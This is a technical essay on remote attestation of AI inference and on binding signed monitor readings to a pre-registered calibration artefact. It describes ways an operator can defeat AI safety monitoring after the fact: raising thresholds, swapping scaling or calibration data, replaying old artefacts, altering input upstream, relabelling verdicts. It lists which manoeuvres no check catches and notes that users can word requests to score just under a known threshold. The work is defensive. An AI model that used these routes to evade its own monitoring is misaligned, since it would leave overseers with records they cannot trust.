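# Remote attestation of AI inference and the integrity of monitoring thresholds

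## What is measured, what is signed, and how a threshold can be changed afterwards

Remote attestation lets a distant party check signed evidence of what software a machine is running. A bank's server can use it to refuse transactions with a machine in an unknown state, and a cloud customer can use it to inspect a rented computer before sending it secrets. Several groups now propose using it for AI inference, the stage at which a trained model answers requests. The hardware would sign a statement of which model and monitoring software it had loaded, and the monitoring software would sign numbers describing the model's behaviour. Customers and regulators could then check those numbers without relying on the claims of the operator, the organisation that runs the model and its monitor and may gain from a favourable result.

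Such numbers mean little without a threshold, which the operator often sets. For example, a hypothetical monitor scores a model once an hour, from 0 for harmless behaviour to 1 for certain harm. Over five hours it gives 0.62, 0.71, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.66. The operator's settings label any score of 0.70 or more as bad, so three of the five hours are bad. A week later the operator edits one line of a configuration file to raise the threshold to 0.85, and no hour is bad any more. The signatures cover the scores, which haven't changed, but not the verdicts, so an auditor who verifies all five scores will find nothing wrong with them.

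*Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of methods for governing AI at inference time, distinguishes monitoring, which shows a regulator what happened, from verification, which shows that the monitoring report is true. The five scores pass verification completely. However, the author of a report can still choose the verdict after seeing the numbers, even if every number is true.

### From the chip maker to a signed reading

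A hash is a short, fixed-length number computed from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash as a given file. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes the signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key signed exactly that message. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends that model makers publish their claims as signed statements, because a signature ties the author's identity to the contents of the claim, though a signed claim can still be false.

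A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents even the machine's administrator should not be able to read or change. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the processor keeps the area's memory encrypted and decrypts it only for computation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design guide *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) adds that debugging tools do not work inside a TEE, so nobody can pause the program or change how it runs. It also says that the TEE can produce signed proof of the code it is running. Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA all have versions of the technology.

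That proof starts with the launch measurement, the hash of the code and configuration loaded into the TEE at start. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, sets out how AMD's server chips compute it. A separate security processor takes the initial memory page by page and at each page updates a running hash L:

L ← Hash(L ‖ page ‖ metadata)

The sign ‖ means joining end to end. Powell notes that the formula is slightly simplified. Each step uses the previous step's result, so altering one page or swapping two changes the final value.

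On request, the security processor then issues a quote, which AMD calls an attestation report. It is a signed statement of the launch measurement, the firmware versions and settings such as the debugging policy. It also includes a 64-byte field that software inside the TEE can fill with any data, which AMD's firmware copies without interpreting. Other platforms add registers that software can fold further hashes into after launch.

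The attestation key is the private key that signs the quote. AMD's chips derive it from a secret unique to each chip and the reported version numbers of four pieces of firmware, so each combination of versions has its own key. The operator never holds this key, except through the hardware attacks that a later section covers.

A stranger has no reason to trust such a key on its own, so AMD issues certificates, which are signed statements that a given public key belongs to a given holder. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, the intermediate key certifies the attestation key of one particular chip, and that key signs the quote. The verifier, the party that checks the evidence, can trace the quote back to the root key. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* gives cloud customers the commands to request a quote that includes a fresh random number (a nonce), fetch the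 chip's certificate from AMD's public server, and then fetch the two certificates above it. According to *AMD Key Distribution Service*, a page from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, these three certificates give the verifier a complete chain of trust.

In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) reduces the verifier's work to three checks. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the launch measurement must match a reference value (the expected hash) that the verifier already trusts, and the nonce must be the one the verifier just sent, so that nobody can replay an old quote.

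The chain of trust can also extend to the software's output. Software inside the TEE generates a key pair, puts the hash of the public key into the 64-byte field, and signs its subsequent output with the private key. Anyone who accepts the quote then has grounds to accept that this software produced the signatures, so the signature on a score of 0.71, for example, can be traced back to AMD.

Many chains involve more parties. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a public draft from the US non-profit MITRE and two companies, distinguishes two kinds of chain. One ends directly at the chip maker's root. In the other, a cloud provider or an online service run by the hardware vendor checks the hardware's report and issues a signed token in its place. One machine may use both, with the main processor's chain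 ending at the root and the graphics processor's passing through a vendor's service. Every such service adds another organisation to trust, and a cloud company that runs its own AI models could end up vouching for itself.

### Two things called a measurement

People in this field use the word "measurement" for the hash of loaded code and also for a number describing behaviour. Fields (2026), in *The Model State Attestation Framework*, a self-published proposal without experiments, uses it both ways in a single passage, first for the records of the boot sequence and then for the health metrics of a running model. The two need separate names. The hash is always a launch measurement. A runtime reading is a number computed while the model runs, such as a monitor's score for one request. ("Attestation" is slippery too: RAND, having described TEEs, goes on to define it as technical assurance about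 properties such as a model's performance or fairness, which no processor can hash.)

The names matter because the two quantities fail in different ways. A launch measurement passes only if it equals its reference value. To make a bad one pass, somebody has to approve different software, and anyone who holds the code and the old reference value can notice. A reading has no single correct value and is judged against a limit. A reading of 0.71 fails if the limit is 0.70 but passes if it is 0.72, and an outsider would find either limit plausible.

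Launch measurements alone would not be enough for a relying party, the party that acts on the attestation result. Spina and colleagues point out that a workload can pass its check at boot and load unauthorised code an hour later, so they want fresh runtime evidence at regular intervals, by default every 60 seconds. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, a system that attests whether an AI agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from the job its owner authorised, whereas most earlier work attested the state of the platform. This is closer to what a relying party wants to know, but somebody has to write the constraints and could later change them.

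Signing a reading can be separate from judging it. The IETF draft *AIR v1* (2026) defines a receipt for a single inference, which is a signed record of the model's identity, hashes of the input and output, and operational telemetry. The draft describes the receipt as evidence, "not an appraisal verdict", so someone else has to appraise it later.

### What turns a reading into a verdict

Readings come mostly from classifiers, probes and drift statistics. A classifier is a second model, usually smaller, that reads a request or an answer and estimates the probability that it belongs to some category, such as instructions for making a weapon. A probe uses the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, rather than the text, and scores how closely they resemble activations recorded during, for example, deceptive answers. Both can score a single request, but a drift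 statistic needs more data because it compares the traffic of an hour or a day with a reference sample.

Fields uses a standard drift statistic, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and requires that

D(pₜ ‖ p₀) = Σ pₜ(x) ln [pₜ(x) / p₀(x)] ≤ D_max

Here p₀ is the distribution of inputs at the time of validation, pₜ is the distribution observed at time t, and the sum runs over the kinds of input x. The statistic is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Suppose that medical questions made up 10% of the reference sample and make up 20% of this hour's traffic. The divergence is then about 0.044, and with a limit of 0.02 the hour is bad. If the operator then substitutes a later reference sample with 15% medical questions, the divergence falls to about 0.009 and the hour is good, although the traffic and the limit have not changed. Fields leaves D_max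 to calibration. There is also no agreed format for such figures. Spina and colleagues accept drift signals from outside tools but leave the schema for them to a future revision.

So the threshold is only one of the items that must be fixed in place. The calibration artefact is the file containing everything used to turn a reading into a verdict: thresholds, scaling constants, time window, monitor version and the identity of the calibration data. The table shows the five readings from the invented monitor with one item changed at a time. The threshold stays at 0.70 except in the first two cases, where the change affects it.

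| Item changed | From | To | Effect on the five readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.85 | Three bad readings become none |
| Calibration data | Ordinary traffic | Traffic with more borderline requests | A rule such as "flag the top 1%" now yields a higher threshold |
| Scaling constant | 1.0 | 0.8 | The highest reading, 0.83, becomes 0.66, so none is bad |
| Time window | One hour | Mean of ten hours | If the five earlier hours averaged 0.60, the mean is 0.66 and the period is good |
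| Monitor version | Original | Retrained | The new monitor gives the same requests new scores |

An operator who promised never to change the threshold could still clear the record by any of the last three routes without breaking that promise. A later section covers the statistics of choosing these values well.

### Who does what in RFC 9334

Whether the operator can make such changes depends on which roles it holds. The usual terms for these roles come from *RFC 9334*, an informational document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues that describes the IETF's architecture for remote attestation procedures (RATS). It defines the roles but does not specify message formats.

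The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, here the one running the model and the monitor. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to collect and sign that evidence. For example, AMD's certificate for a chip's attestation key is an endorsement. A reference-value provider supplies the values expected in the evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with these reference values under a set of rules, called the appraisal policy, and issues an attestation result. The relying party uses that result to make decisions such as whether to send data or renew a licence.

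Another role, the verifier owner, gets less attention but matters most for thresholds. The owner is the entity, "typically an administrator", authorized to configure the verifier's appraisal policy. Birkholz and colleagues allow evidence to include telemetry and say a policy may check that a value lies within a range, so the architecture lets an administrator set a threshold. In their terms, the score of 0.71 is evidence, the limit of 0.70 belongs to the policy or the reference values, and "bad" is an attestation result.

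Birkholz and colleagues allow one organisation to hold several roles, but they tell implementers to check that the expected security properties still hold when the roles are not separated. They also warn that if an attacker can modify appraisal policies or reference values, the "integrity of the process is compromised".

How much assurance the relying party loses depends on which roles the operator fills. An operator that runs only the attester is the ordinary case, because the hardware signs with a key the operator does not hold. If the operator also provides the reference values, it approves its own software, which may include a monitor that reads its threshold from an editable file. The quote will match those values, but the relying party will learn only that the operator ran the software it chose.

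An operator that is also the verifier owner can change a threshold without forging anything. The framework of Spina and colleagues has roughly this arrangement. The platform vendor fixes the expected values for the kernel and operating system, and a customer cannot override them, but the application operator sets the policy for runtime behaviour and so can change the behavioural limits. They call the configuration of the appraiser (the component that judges evidence), including its evaluation thresholds, a "trust-critical input", and note that a tampered appraiser could sign false passes "with full authority".

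Running the verifier also helps the operator because outsiders may then see only the results. Spina and colleagues place the appraiser inside or next to the TEE and keep the raw evidence there, partly for privacy and partly because kernel checks can involve gigabytes of memory. These are good reasons, but a relying party that receives only the result "good", without the value of 0.71, cannot repeat the comparison at 0.70. The endorser's role is the hardest for an operator to take over, though Birkholz and colleagues mention that device owners sometimes want to run their own endorser. If an operator does this, the chain of trust ends with the operator.

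*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares an operator's own signed log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, since in both cases "the witness is also the suspect". A flight recorder is better evidence because someone else builds and seals it, and an independent investigator opens it. Hardware attestation provides the equivalent of the sealed recorder, but an operator who also owns the verifier still decides which recorded values count as a fault.

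### The operator as the adversary

The makers of TEEs designed them against a different adversary. In Powell's account of AMD's design, the customer who owns the software trusts the cloud provider only to keep it running. The chip sends its report to that customer, who holds the expected values and the policy and decides whether to accept it. For AI inference on rented machines, the customer is the operator, so the hardware was designed to protect the party now under suspicion.

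The threat comes from the operator, a legitimate business with administrator rights over its own service. It can install new software, restart machines, edit configuration files, see every reading and choose which records to hand over, but it cannot forge a quote or alter the memory of a running TEE. Something has gone wrong with the model, the monitor has detected it, and the signed readings record it correctly. The operator still wants the relying party to accept that the state was good.

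The verdict V(c, r) depends on the readings r and the calibration artefact c in force when the monitor produced them. An operator reclassifies after the fact by choosing a new artefact c′, with r already known, so that V(c′, r) is good, and presenting that as the verdict for the period. The signature on r remains valid whatever c′ the operator picks. Choosing c′ is easy at that point because the operator can see that any threshold above 0.83 would give a clean record, whereas before the five hours began it would have had to guess how high the scores would go.

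Existing threat lists cover similar attacks but mostly omit this one. Bicakci, writing about AI that scores grant applications, considers an insider who alters scores before anyone records them, and the use of a wrong model or scoring rubric. In the case considered here, the scores are intact and the right threshold was in place when the monitor ran. Spina and colleagues include an insider with valid credentials, but the abilities they list are deploying compromised workloads, planting malware and modifying kernel modules. Changing a number in a settings file requires none of these. Pattern Labs and Anthropic come closer to this case. They observe that even where staff cannot log in to the machines, they can typically still use a set of administrative interfaces, called the control plane, to shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service, including its security policy.

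Birkholz and colleagues count the verifier's use of the latest appraisal policy as part of freshness. This is sensible for firmware, since a version that looked safe last month may have a known vulnerability today. But when the verifier appraises a record of past behaviour, the same rule can help the operator, who may have written the latest policy after reading the scores.

There can be good reasons to change a threshold. A monitor may raise so many false alarms that staff stop reading them, or an update to the model may shift all its scores upwards. Spina and colleagues provide for a learning period in which deviations produce alerts without consequences while operators refine their profiles. In the invented example, an operator might announce on Monday that the limit will be 0.85 from Tuesday, publish the false alarms that justify it, and leave last week's three bad hours on the record.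 Another operator might overwrite the file and regenerate last week's report. Both end up with 0.85, so a relying party cannot tell from the number which of them was honest. It has to know when the change took effect, which readings it covered and whether the old verdicts survive.

One way to avoid the question is to have someone other than the judged party do the calibration. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking that a hired provider trained a model honestly, does this. Before the provider starts, the model's owner, an audit committee or an independent calibration service runs a few intervals of honest training on several kinds of chip and records how much the results differ between chips. Those differences set the boundary, and the committee can check the calibration. However, *OVIG* concerns training, and it assumes that calibration happens once and the boundary can be reused. A monitor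 at inference faces new users and new versions of the model, so somebody, often the operator, will have to recalibrate it from time to time.

An operator may publish a new limit and the reason for it, but also apply it to old readings. This can be fair, for example if the old monitor was faulty. A relying party who still has the file with the old limit of 0.70, and proof of its date, can work out the verdict under each limit and ask about the difference. If the only surviving copy is on the operator's machine, the new limit of 0.85 may look as though it had always applied.

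## Theory: binding a signed reading to the calibration that judges it

A relying party needs proof of which calibration artefact was in force, and when it took effect, to judge last week's readings by last week's limit. Hashes and signatures can supply that proof in five steps. From here on, A stands for the artefact file and c for its hash (in the formula V(c, r) above, c was the file itself).

### The protocol, step by step

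Step 1 is to write the artefact in a canonical form, the one permitted way of writing its contents, and to hash the result:

c = H(A)

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define such a form for JSON, a text format that many programs use for settings. It sorts the field names, drops the whitespace between them and allows only one way of writing each number, so 4.50 becomes 4.5. The artefact of the invented monitor might then read:

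`{"bad_if":">=","data":"sample-1","monitor":"v1","scale":1,"threshold":0.7,"version":1,"window_s":3600}`

Without a canonical form, an honest operator who typed 0.70 on one machine and 0.7 on another would get two unrelated hashes. Joining the bare values end to end would be ambiguous, because a threshold of 0.7 followed by a window of 12 gives the same characters as a threshold of 0.71 followed by a window of 2. *RFC 8785* treats numbers as 64-bit values, but many monitors compute with 32 bits, and the nearest 32-bit number to 0.7 is about 0.69999999. Unless the artefact also fixes the precision, a reading exactly at the limit can count as bad inside the monitor and good on the verifier's computer.

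In step 2 the operator registers c with an outside party before the monitor takes any reading. The outside party adds the time t_c and returns a signature:

T = Sign_outside(c, t_c)

The RFC Editor's *RFC 9943 SCITT Architecture* (2026), which describes services that record signed statements about software and other goods, compares registration to having a document notarized. The service needs only c, so it doesn't need access to the threshold. But someone must keep A, because a file can't be recovered from its hash. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, encounters this problem in a protocol that checks an AI pipeline's output by rerunning the pipeline. The protocol hashes together the similarity measure, the threshold, the software environment and the period for which the operator must keep the evidence available. If the operator fails to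 produce the file behind the hash within that period, the result is "unavailable", and a challenger can't tell whether the operator refused or the network failed. Depositing a copy of A with an auditor at registration avoids a dispute over which happened.

Step 3 takes place when the TEE starts. As before, the software inside generates a key pair (sk, pk) and puts the hash of pk in the quote's 64-byte field, here followed by the verifier's nonce n:

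Q = Sign_AK(launch measurement, registers, H(pk) ‖ n)

AK is the attestation key. A 32-byte hash and a 32-byte nonce fill the field exactly.

In step 4 the monitor computes each verdict inside the TEE and signs a record of it:

eᵢ = (tᵢ, nᵢ, h_model, h_monitor, c, rᵢ, vᵢ, H(eᵢ₋₁)), with vᵢ = V(A, rᵢ)

σᵢ = Sign_sk(eᵢ)

Each record contains the time, the verifier's latest nonce, the reading, the verdict, and hashes of the model, the monitor, the artefact and the previous record. Hashing a large model for every request would be slow, so *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result in every later signed statement. Including the previous record's hash makes it hard to alter or remove a record from the middle of the series, though a later section describes what this does not prevent.

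The signed record gives evidence of what was computed, which a quote alone does not. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) point out in *VECODI* that remote attestation certifies which software a device has installed but does not guarantee what the device then computes. They propose a proof of execution, which ties together the verifier's challenge, a function's code, its input and its output, and which the device issues only if the function ran to completion. The record eᵢ does the same for the function V. Their scheme added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time on a small microcontroller, so the added time is no great obstacle to signing every verdict.

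Step 5 belongs to the verifier, who

1. checks the quote's certificates, launch measurement and nonce, as for any attestation;
2. hashes pk and looks for the result in the quote;
3. checks the signature on every record and the link to the record before it;
4. obtains A, confirms that H(A) = c, and confirms that t_c is earlier than the first record that contains c;
5. recomputes V(A, rᵢ) and compares it with vᵢ.

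*ActiveEvidence* (2026) applies a similar check to a system that decides which evidence to acquire before it answers. A verifier recomputes the system's choices from a committed record and confirms that the final decision matches a stopping threshold fixed beforehand. The controller's own hashes prove only that the record is consistent with the fixed rules, so a separate monitor logs every request and an external store holds the commitment.

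### What happens when 0.70 becomes 0.85

Suppose the operator registers the artefact above on Sunday and the monitor takes its five readings on Monday. Every check passes, and the verifier counts the same three bad hours as before. A week later, the operator wishes the limit had been 0.85 and can try four things.

If it edits the file and gives the verifier the new version, A′, then H(A′) differs from the c in Monday's records and the hash comparison fails. If it gives the verifier the original file with a report of five good hours, the recomputed verdicts contradict the report. If it rewrites the records with the hash of A′ and five good verdicts, the signatures fail because it has no access to sk.

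In the fourth, more careful attempt, the operator restarts the TEE with A′ loaded, registers the new hash, and obtains a genuine quote for a new key and genuine signatures made with that key. The certificates, launch measurement, key, signatures and hash all pass, but the dates fail because the outside party registered A′ a week after the readings. The operator also cannot pass the new records off as Monday's, because they lack Monday's nonces.

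The outside party's signature proves that c existed on Sunday, and the nonce the verifier sent on Monday proves that the records did not exist before then, so the proof of order doesn't depend on the clock of the operator's machine. A monitor with thousands of relying parties cannot answer a separate challenge from each, but Sokolov notes that the IETF architecture also accepts an epoch identifier, a value that an outside source sends to everyone at intervals.

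Alimoğlu's protocol has no separate step 2. It submits the hashes of the policy and the output in a single commitment after the computation has finished, so the public ledger never records the policy alone. Alimoğlu concedes that a dishonest operator could choose the measure and the threshold after seeing its own output. Preventing this would require an earlier commitment signed by whoever ordered the computation, and the protocol does not define one. Writing a commitment to a public test blockchain took between 10.9 and 17.8 seconds in Alimoğlu's trials, nearly all of it spent waiting for confirmation. That is a long time to add to every reading, but it is trivial for an artefact that changes once a month, so the delay is a poor reason to omit the earlier commitment.

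The commitment should precede the requests as well as the readings. Otherwise, an operator with a stored batch of requests and a private copy of the monitor could score the batch, choose a convenient threshold, register it, and only then run the batch through the attested monitor. The registration would still predate the attested readings. This is harder to do with live traffic, because users are waiting for answers, than with a test set the operator has chosen.

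### Four places to fix the artefact

The protocol puts c into every record. An operator could also fix the artefact inside the launch image, in a runtime register, or as a reference value that the verifier holds. All four methods expose a secret change to the artefact, and they differ mainly in how difficult they make an honest change.

The launch image is the strictest place to keep the threshold. According to Intel's 2025 specification of TDX, its TEE for virtual machines, the launch measurement covers each memory page that the host adds before launch. Pages that the host adds later arrive filled with zeros, and the chip does not measure them. If the software reads its threshold from a disk after launch, the threshold does not affect the launch measurement. Putting the threshold file in the image brings it into the measurement. Attestation can also cover the arguments passed to a program.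 Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a blog post by a company that sells such services, describes a key broker that withholds the key for a model's weights from a program started from the right image with different arguments.

But a lawful recalibration then requires building a new image, sending a new reference value to every verifier and restarting every machine. The new value also shows only that something in the image changed, which could be one digit of the threshold or the entire monitor. Intel's chips have a separate 48-byte field that the host sets at launch and nobody can change afterwards. It can hold a 48-byte hash of A, so a new threshold requires a restart but not a new image. The software in the image must refuse any file whose hash doesn't match the field.

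A runtime register avoids the restart. Software cannot overwrite such a register and can only extend it:

R′ = H(R ‖ H(A))

Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, explain that nobody can remove an entry because the register is updated with a one-way hash. Suppose the monitor loads the artefact with threshold 0.70, then the one with 0.85, then the first one again. The register, initially R₀, becomes R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ c₁), then R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ c₂), then R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ c₁). R₃ differs from R₁, so the temporary change to 0.85 stays visible until a restart clears the register. An honest recalibration requires one more extension. The verifier needs the complete list of entries to interpret the final value, and even then knows only which artefacts the machine loaded, not which one was used to judge the reading of 0.78.

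Each signed record includes the hash of the calibration artefact that produced its verdict. If the operator recalibrates after record 1,000, that record keeps the hash c₁ and record 1,001 carries c₂. This suits an operator who recalibrates often. However, the monitoring software fills in the hash itself, so the hash is only as trustworthy as the launch measurement of that software. Any artefact would also pass unless an outside party decided which ones were acceptable.

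That decision requires a reference value. In *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of large generative models, the verifier obtains the expected values from a trusted party instead of computing them. For a recalibration, the trusted party issues a new value with a starting date, and the machine only needs to load the new file. The assurance this provides depends on who the trusted party is. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) considers a verifier under the same administrative control as the party whose decisions it checks. It calls the resulting assurance "weaker in kind, not merely lower in degree" and would require a label disclosing the common control.

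These options combine well. The code that loads the artefact and computes the verdict belongs in the launch image, where changes are rare and should be conspicuous. Each record should contain the hash c, and someone other than the operator should keep a dated list of accepted hashes. An honest operator then recalibrates by registering a new file, with the reason for the change, before the new limit takes effect. The outside party can also restrict who may register files. Microsoft's documentation for its signing service describes policies that allow only permitted issuers to register statements, so a regulator could require a second signature from an auditor. *RFC 9943* likewise has the service check that a statement meets its policy before recording it.

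### Restoring an old artefact

An operator can loosen its monitoring by reusing a lax threshold that was approved earlier. Suppose artefact 7 set a limit of 0.85 for an older monitor whose scores ran high, and artefact 8, with a limit of 0.70, replaced it in September. In October the operator loads artefact 7 again. The outside party registered artefact 7's hash long before the October readings, and the recomputed verdicts match the records, so all five of the verifier's checks pass.

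The verifier must also know that artefact 7 expired when artefact 8 began. Bicakci makes the general point that an out-of-date reference manifest, the list of expected hashes, weakens attestation evidence. Alimoğlu addresses this with a blockchain program that rejects any commitment whose sequence number isn't higher than the last one from the same party. This stops an operator from replaying or backdating a superseded commitment, but two commitments with increasing numbers can still contradict each other. The program therefore also requires each commitment to name its predecessor and accepts only one from each party for each job identifier. An operator can still make two claims about a single run by describing it under two identifiers.

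The record of the highest number must be kept outside the operator's machine, because a restarted TEE begins with empty memory and the operator can restore its disk from a backup. Including the hash of the intended monitor in each artefact also helps. The hash in artefact 7 would then not match the newer monitor's hash in the October records.

Returning to an earlier threshold can be legitimate, for instance when a new monitor turns out to be faulty. In *ZK-SenseLM* (2025), a design for verifiable sensing with radio signals, an older version of a model fails verification unless somebody registers it again. For thresholds, the operator would similarly register the contents of artefact 7 as artefact 9, with a new starting date and no effect on September.

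### Which check catches which manoeuvre

The table assumes an outside party that registers each artefact with its period of validity. In the rows marked "None", the operator defeats every check described so far.

| What the operator does | What catches it |
|---|---|
| Edits the threshold in the file after the readings | H(A′) differs from the c in the records |
| Rewrites old records to match the new file | The signatures fail |
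| Restarts with a new artefact and applies it to the old period | Its registration is later than the readings |
| Replays an old quote | The nonce is wrong |
| Restores an older approved artefact | Its period of validity has ended (hash and signatures pass) |
| Changes a scaling constant inside the artefact | H(A′) differs from c |
| Alters the scaling upstream of the monitor, in code that no hash covers | **None** |
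| Swaps the monitor for a more lenient one | The monitor hash or the launch measurement differs from its reference value |
| Changes the labels of states inside the artefact | H(A′) differs from c |
| Relabels states in a report written from the records | **None**, unless the relying party reads the records |
| Runs several copies with different registered artefacts and shows the best | **None**, without proof that the records are complete |
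| Registers a threshold that was too lax from the start | **None** |

Sokolov tested three of these checks in a small experiment. An emulated security chip held a stand-in for the model's hash in a register and signed quotes that covered the hash of an outcome and a nonce. When Sokolov changed the stand-in, the verifier reported a mismatch. It classed a replayed quote as expired and rejected a forged outcome presented with a valid quote. The emulation demonstrates the logic of the checks but does not test the security of real hardware.

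Upstream scaling deserves more attention because it needs no tampering with anything the protocol covers. If the monitor takes its input from a gateway program, the operator can change the gateway to pass on only the first 200 words of each request. The monitor, the artefact and the signatures are unchanged, but the scores fall. Such a change can also be accidental. In an early run of Alimoğlu's experiment, the tool that called the language model silently picked up settings from the computer it ran on, and two honest answers to the same question differed by 0.95 on a measure whose limit was later calibrated at about 0.61. Alimoğlu discarded those answers and fixed the system prompt.

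Kiri and colleagues deal with this by including the code that reads the camera in the function they attest. Their proof also covers the preprocessing parameters. A language-model service could do something similar by terminating the user's encrypted connection inside the TEE and adding a hash of the request, as it arrived, to the record. The user could then check that the monitor had received the whole request. Few users would bother, but an auditor could check a sample by sending test requests.

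Relabelling is harder to track because it can happen in any document based on the records. In one innocent example, Sokolov maps a draft standard's "warning" and "contraindicated" results to the single label "contested". That may be a sensible simplification, but someone who sees only the label can't tell a mild discrepancy from a serious one. Any later change to the mapping alters c if the mapping is part of A. But when a dashboard or an annual report applies the mapping, no signature is involved, so an operator can rename "bad" to "elevated" without changing a threshold.

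### Signing the whole inference policy

The upstream problem extends well beyond monitors. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, a conceptual paper from August 2026, argues that an audit of a model tells little about the service built on it, because the operator can change the model's answers without touching its weights. A language model gives every candidate for the next word a score z(w), called a logit, and the service converts the scores into probabilities and draws a word. An inference policy can intervene just before the draw:

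z′(w) = z(w) + λ s(w)

Here s(w) expresses how well a word serves the operator's purpose and λ sets the strength of the intervention. Camargo shows that such a policy can produce any distribution Q, provided that Q uses only words to which the model already gives some probability. If the model's own distribution is P, the operator sets

s(w) = (1/λ) ln [Q(w) / P(w)]

and the service answers exactly according to Q. For example, suppose a model recommends two brands equally often. Adding 0.34 to the logit of one and subtracting 0.51 from the other changes the split to 70–30. A different model might have learned a 70–30 split in training, and nobody who sees only the answers could tell the two services apart.

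Camargo therefore proposes that the service run inside a TEE and sign a statement covering all the relevant parts:

Σ = Sign_K(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

θ is the model's weights, I the inference policy, S the settings of the sampler that draws the words, C the serving code and t the time. The policy includes any steering of the model's internal activations, any change to the logits, and any filters. Camargo adds a signed log of policy changes and a review by independent auditors. Hashing the parts separately lets an auditor see that only the sampler changed between two dates, while a single signature over all of them prevents an operator from pairing Monday's weights with Friday's policy.

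Later in the paper, Camargo sketches a deployment manifest that partly overlaps with this signed statement. The manifest adds hashes of the hidden system prompt, the documents the service retrieves and the activation steering, but it omits the serving code and the time. A full scheme needs the items from both lists, because an operator could change the system prompt unnoticed under the signed statement alone, or the serving code under the manifest alone.

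A monitor's threshold would count as part of the filters, so moving it from 0.70 to 0.85 would change H(I). But Σ contains no reading, verdict or nonce. It records which policy the service was running at time t, but not how that policy judged any particular hour. The two schemes can be combined if the service signs the hashes from both of Camargo's lists, including the system prompt's hash, and the calibration artefact repeats those hashes to identify the deployment it was made for. The hash of the policy would have to leave out the artefact, since a file cannot contain its own hash. A verifier can then reject a verdict if the operator has changed the system prompt since the last calibration, even if the threshold is the same. This is useful because a monitor calibrated on one style of answer may score another style differently. Alimoğlu hashes the threshold and the software environment together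 for the same reason, because a threshold calibrated on one machine needs recalibrating on another.

Camargo would let an operator commit to "the version or hash" of its policies. A hash is much better, because a version name can cover many configurations. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt with the same settings to six OpenAI model names for two months and collected 69,600 responses. Each response carried a short code that, according to OpenAI's documentation, identifies the configuration behind the service. Each model name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses. Names that include a date, which researchers treat as fixed versions, also fell within this range. The codes may reflect changes in hardware or serving software rather than in weights,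 but a claim about a named version still did not refer to a single configuration. The label "Monitor v1" in the example artefact likewise does not identify a single configuration.

### Sameness and adequacy

When H(A) equals c, the verifier knows that the file is the one the operator registered, but the file may still be bad. An operator could register a threshold of 0.99 on Sunday, collect five good verdicts on Monday and pass every check. Ristea and Mavroudis divide any safety claim into two assertions: that somebody evaluated a configuration and found it had some property, and that the system in use is that configuration. A hash can verify only the second. Camargo likewise says that a TEE can establish that a policy ran, but not that it was neutral, fair, justified or lawful.

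*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies schemes in which a company commits to a model and then proves to an auditor, without revealing the model, that it is accurate or fair. Luck and colleagues took the role of a dishonest company that knew the auditor's test data in advance and used it to construct its training data. Their model passed an audit that required 99% accuracy but scored about 30% on fresh data from the same source. The cryptography worked as intended, since the company deployed exactly the model it had committed to. Six of the nine published schemes they reviewed were at least partly open to such attacks.

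Their remedy is to use test data that is independent of the model and its training data. For a monitor, the auditor should wait until the operator has registered c, then draw fresh examples, some harmful and some not, to see how many the threshold misses. Public benchmarks are unsuitable, as are last year's examples if the operator has seen them. The operator must also fix the threshold before the readings are taken.

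A threshold can also work for one purpose but not another. Alimoğlu calibrated a limit of 0.608 on half of a set of questions and tested it on the other half. It accepted 44 of 45 honest reruns and rejected 104 of 105 answers that belonged to different questions. But it also accepted an attacker's fabricated answer to the right question in 27 of 29 trials. Rerunning the pipeline more often didn't help, because more samples make the estimated distance more precise without moving it past the limit.

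Alimoğlu got better results by replacing the constant with a separate threshold for each execution, derived from the spread of fresh reruns. Without rejecting any honest answer, these thresholds caught 19 of the 29 fabrications, while the best constant caught 9. An operator can register such a rule instead of a number. The artefact then contains the procedure and the identity of its inputs, and the verifier recomputes the threshold and then the verdict. This suits drift statistics, where the limit often depends on recent traffic, but the records must also bind the rule's inputs, because anyone who can influence them can influence the limit.

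Registration makes a lax threshold easier to criticise. An operator who registers 0.99 has to defend it in advance to people who can compare it with other operators' limits and with the operator's own earlier artefacts. If the operator instead moves its threshold to 0.85 after the fact, it has to defend the change only if someone notices.

### Thresholds that must stay secret

That kind of criticism is possible only if outsiders can read the artefact, and sometimes they should not be able to. A user who knows that the limit is 0.70 can reword a harmful request until it scores 0.69.

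Publishing only c = H(A) gives less protection than it seems to. If an outsider knows the other fields and the threshold has two decimal places, there are 101 possible files from 0.00 to 1.00, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in well under a second. The operator should therefore add a long random number s, called a salt, and publish

com = H(s ‖ A)

Luck and colleagues state that such a commitment must be hiding, so that com reveals nothing about A, and binding, so that the operator cannot later open com to a different file. A salt of 32 random bytes makes guessing infeasible.

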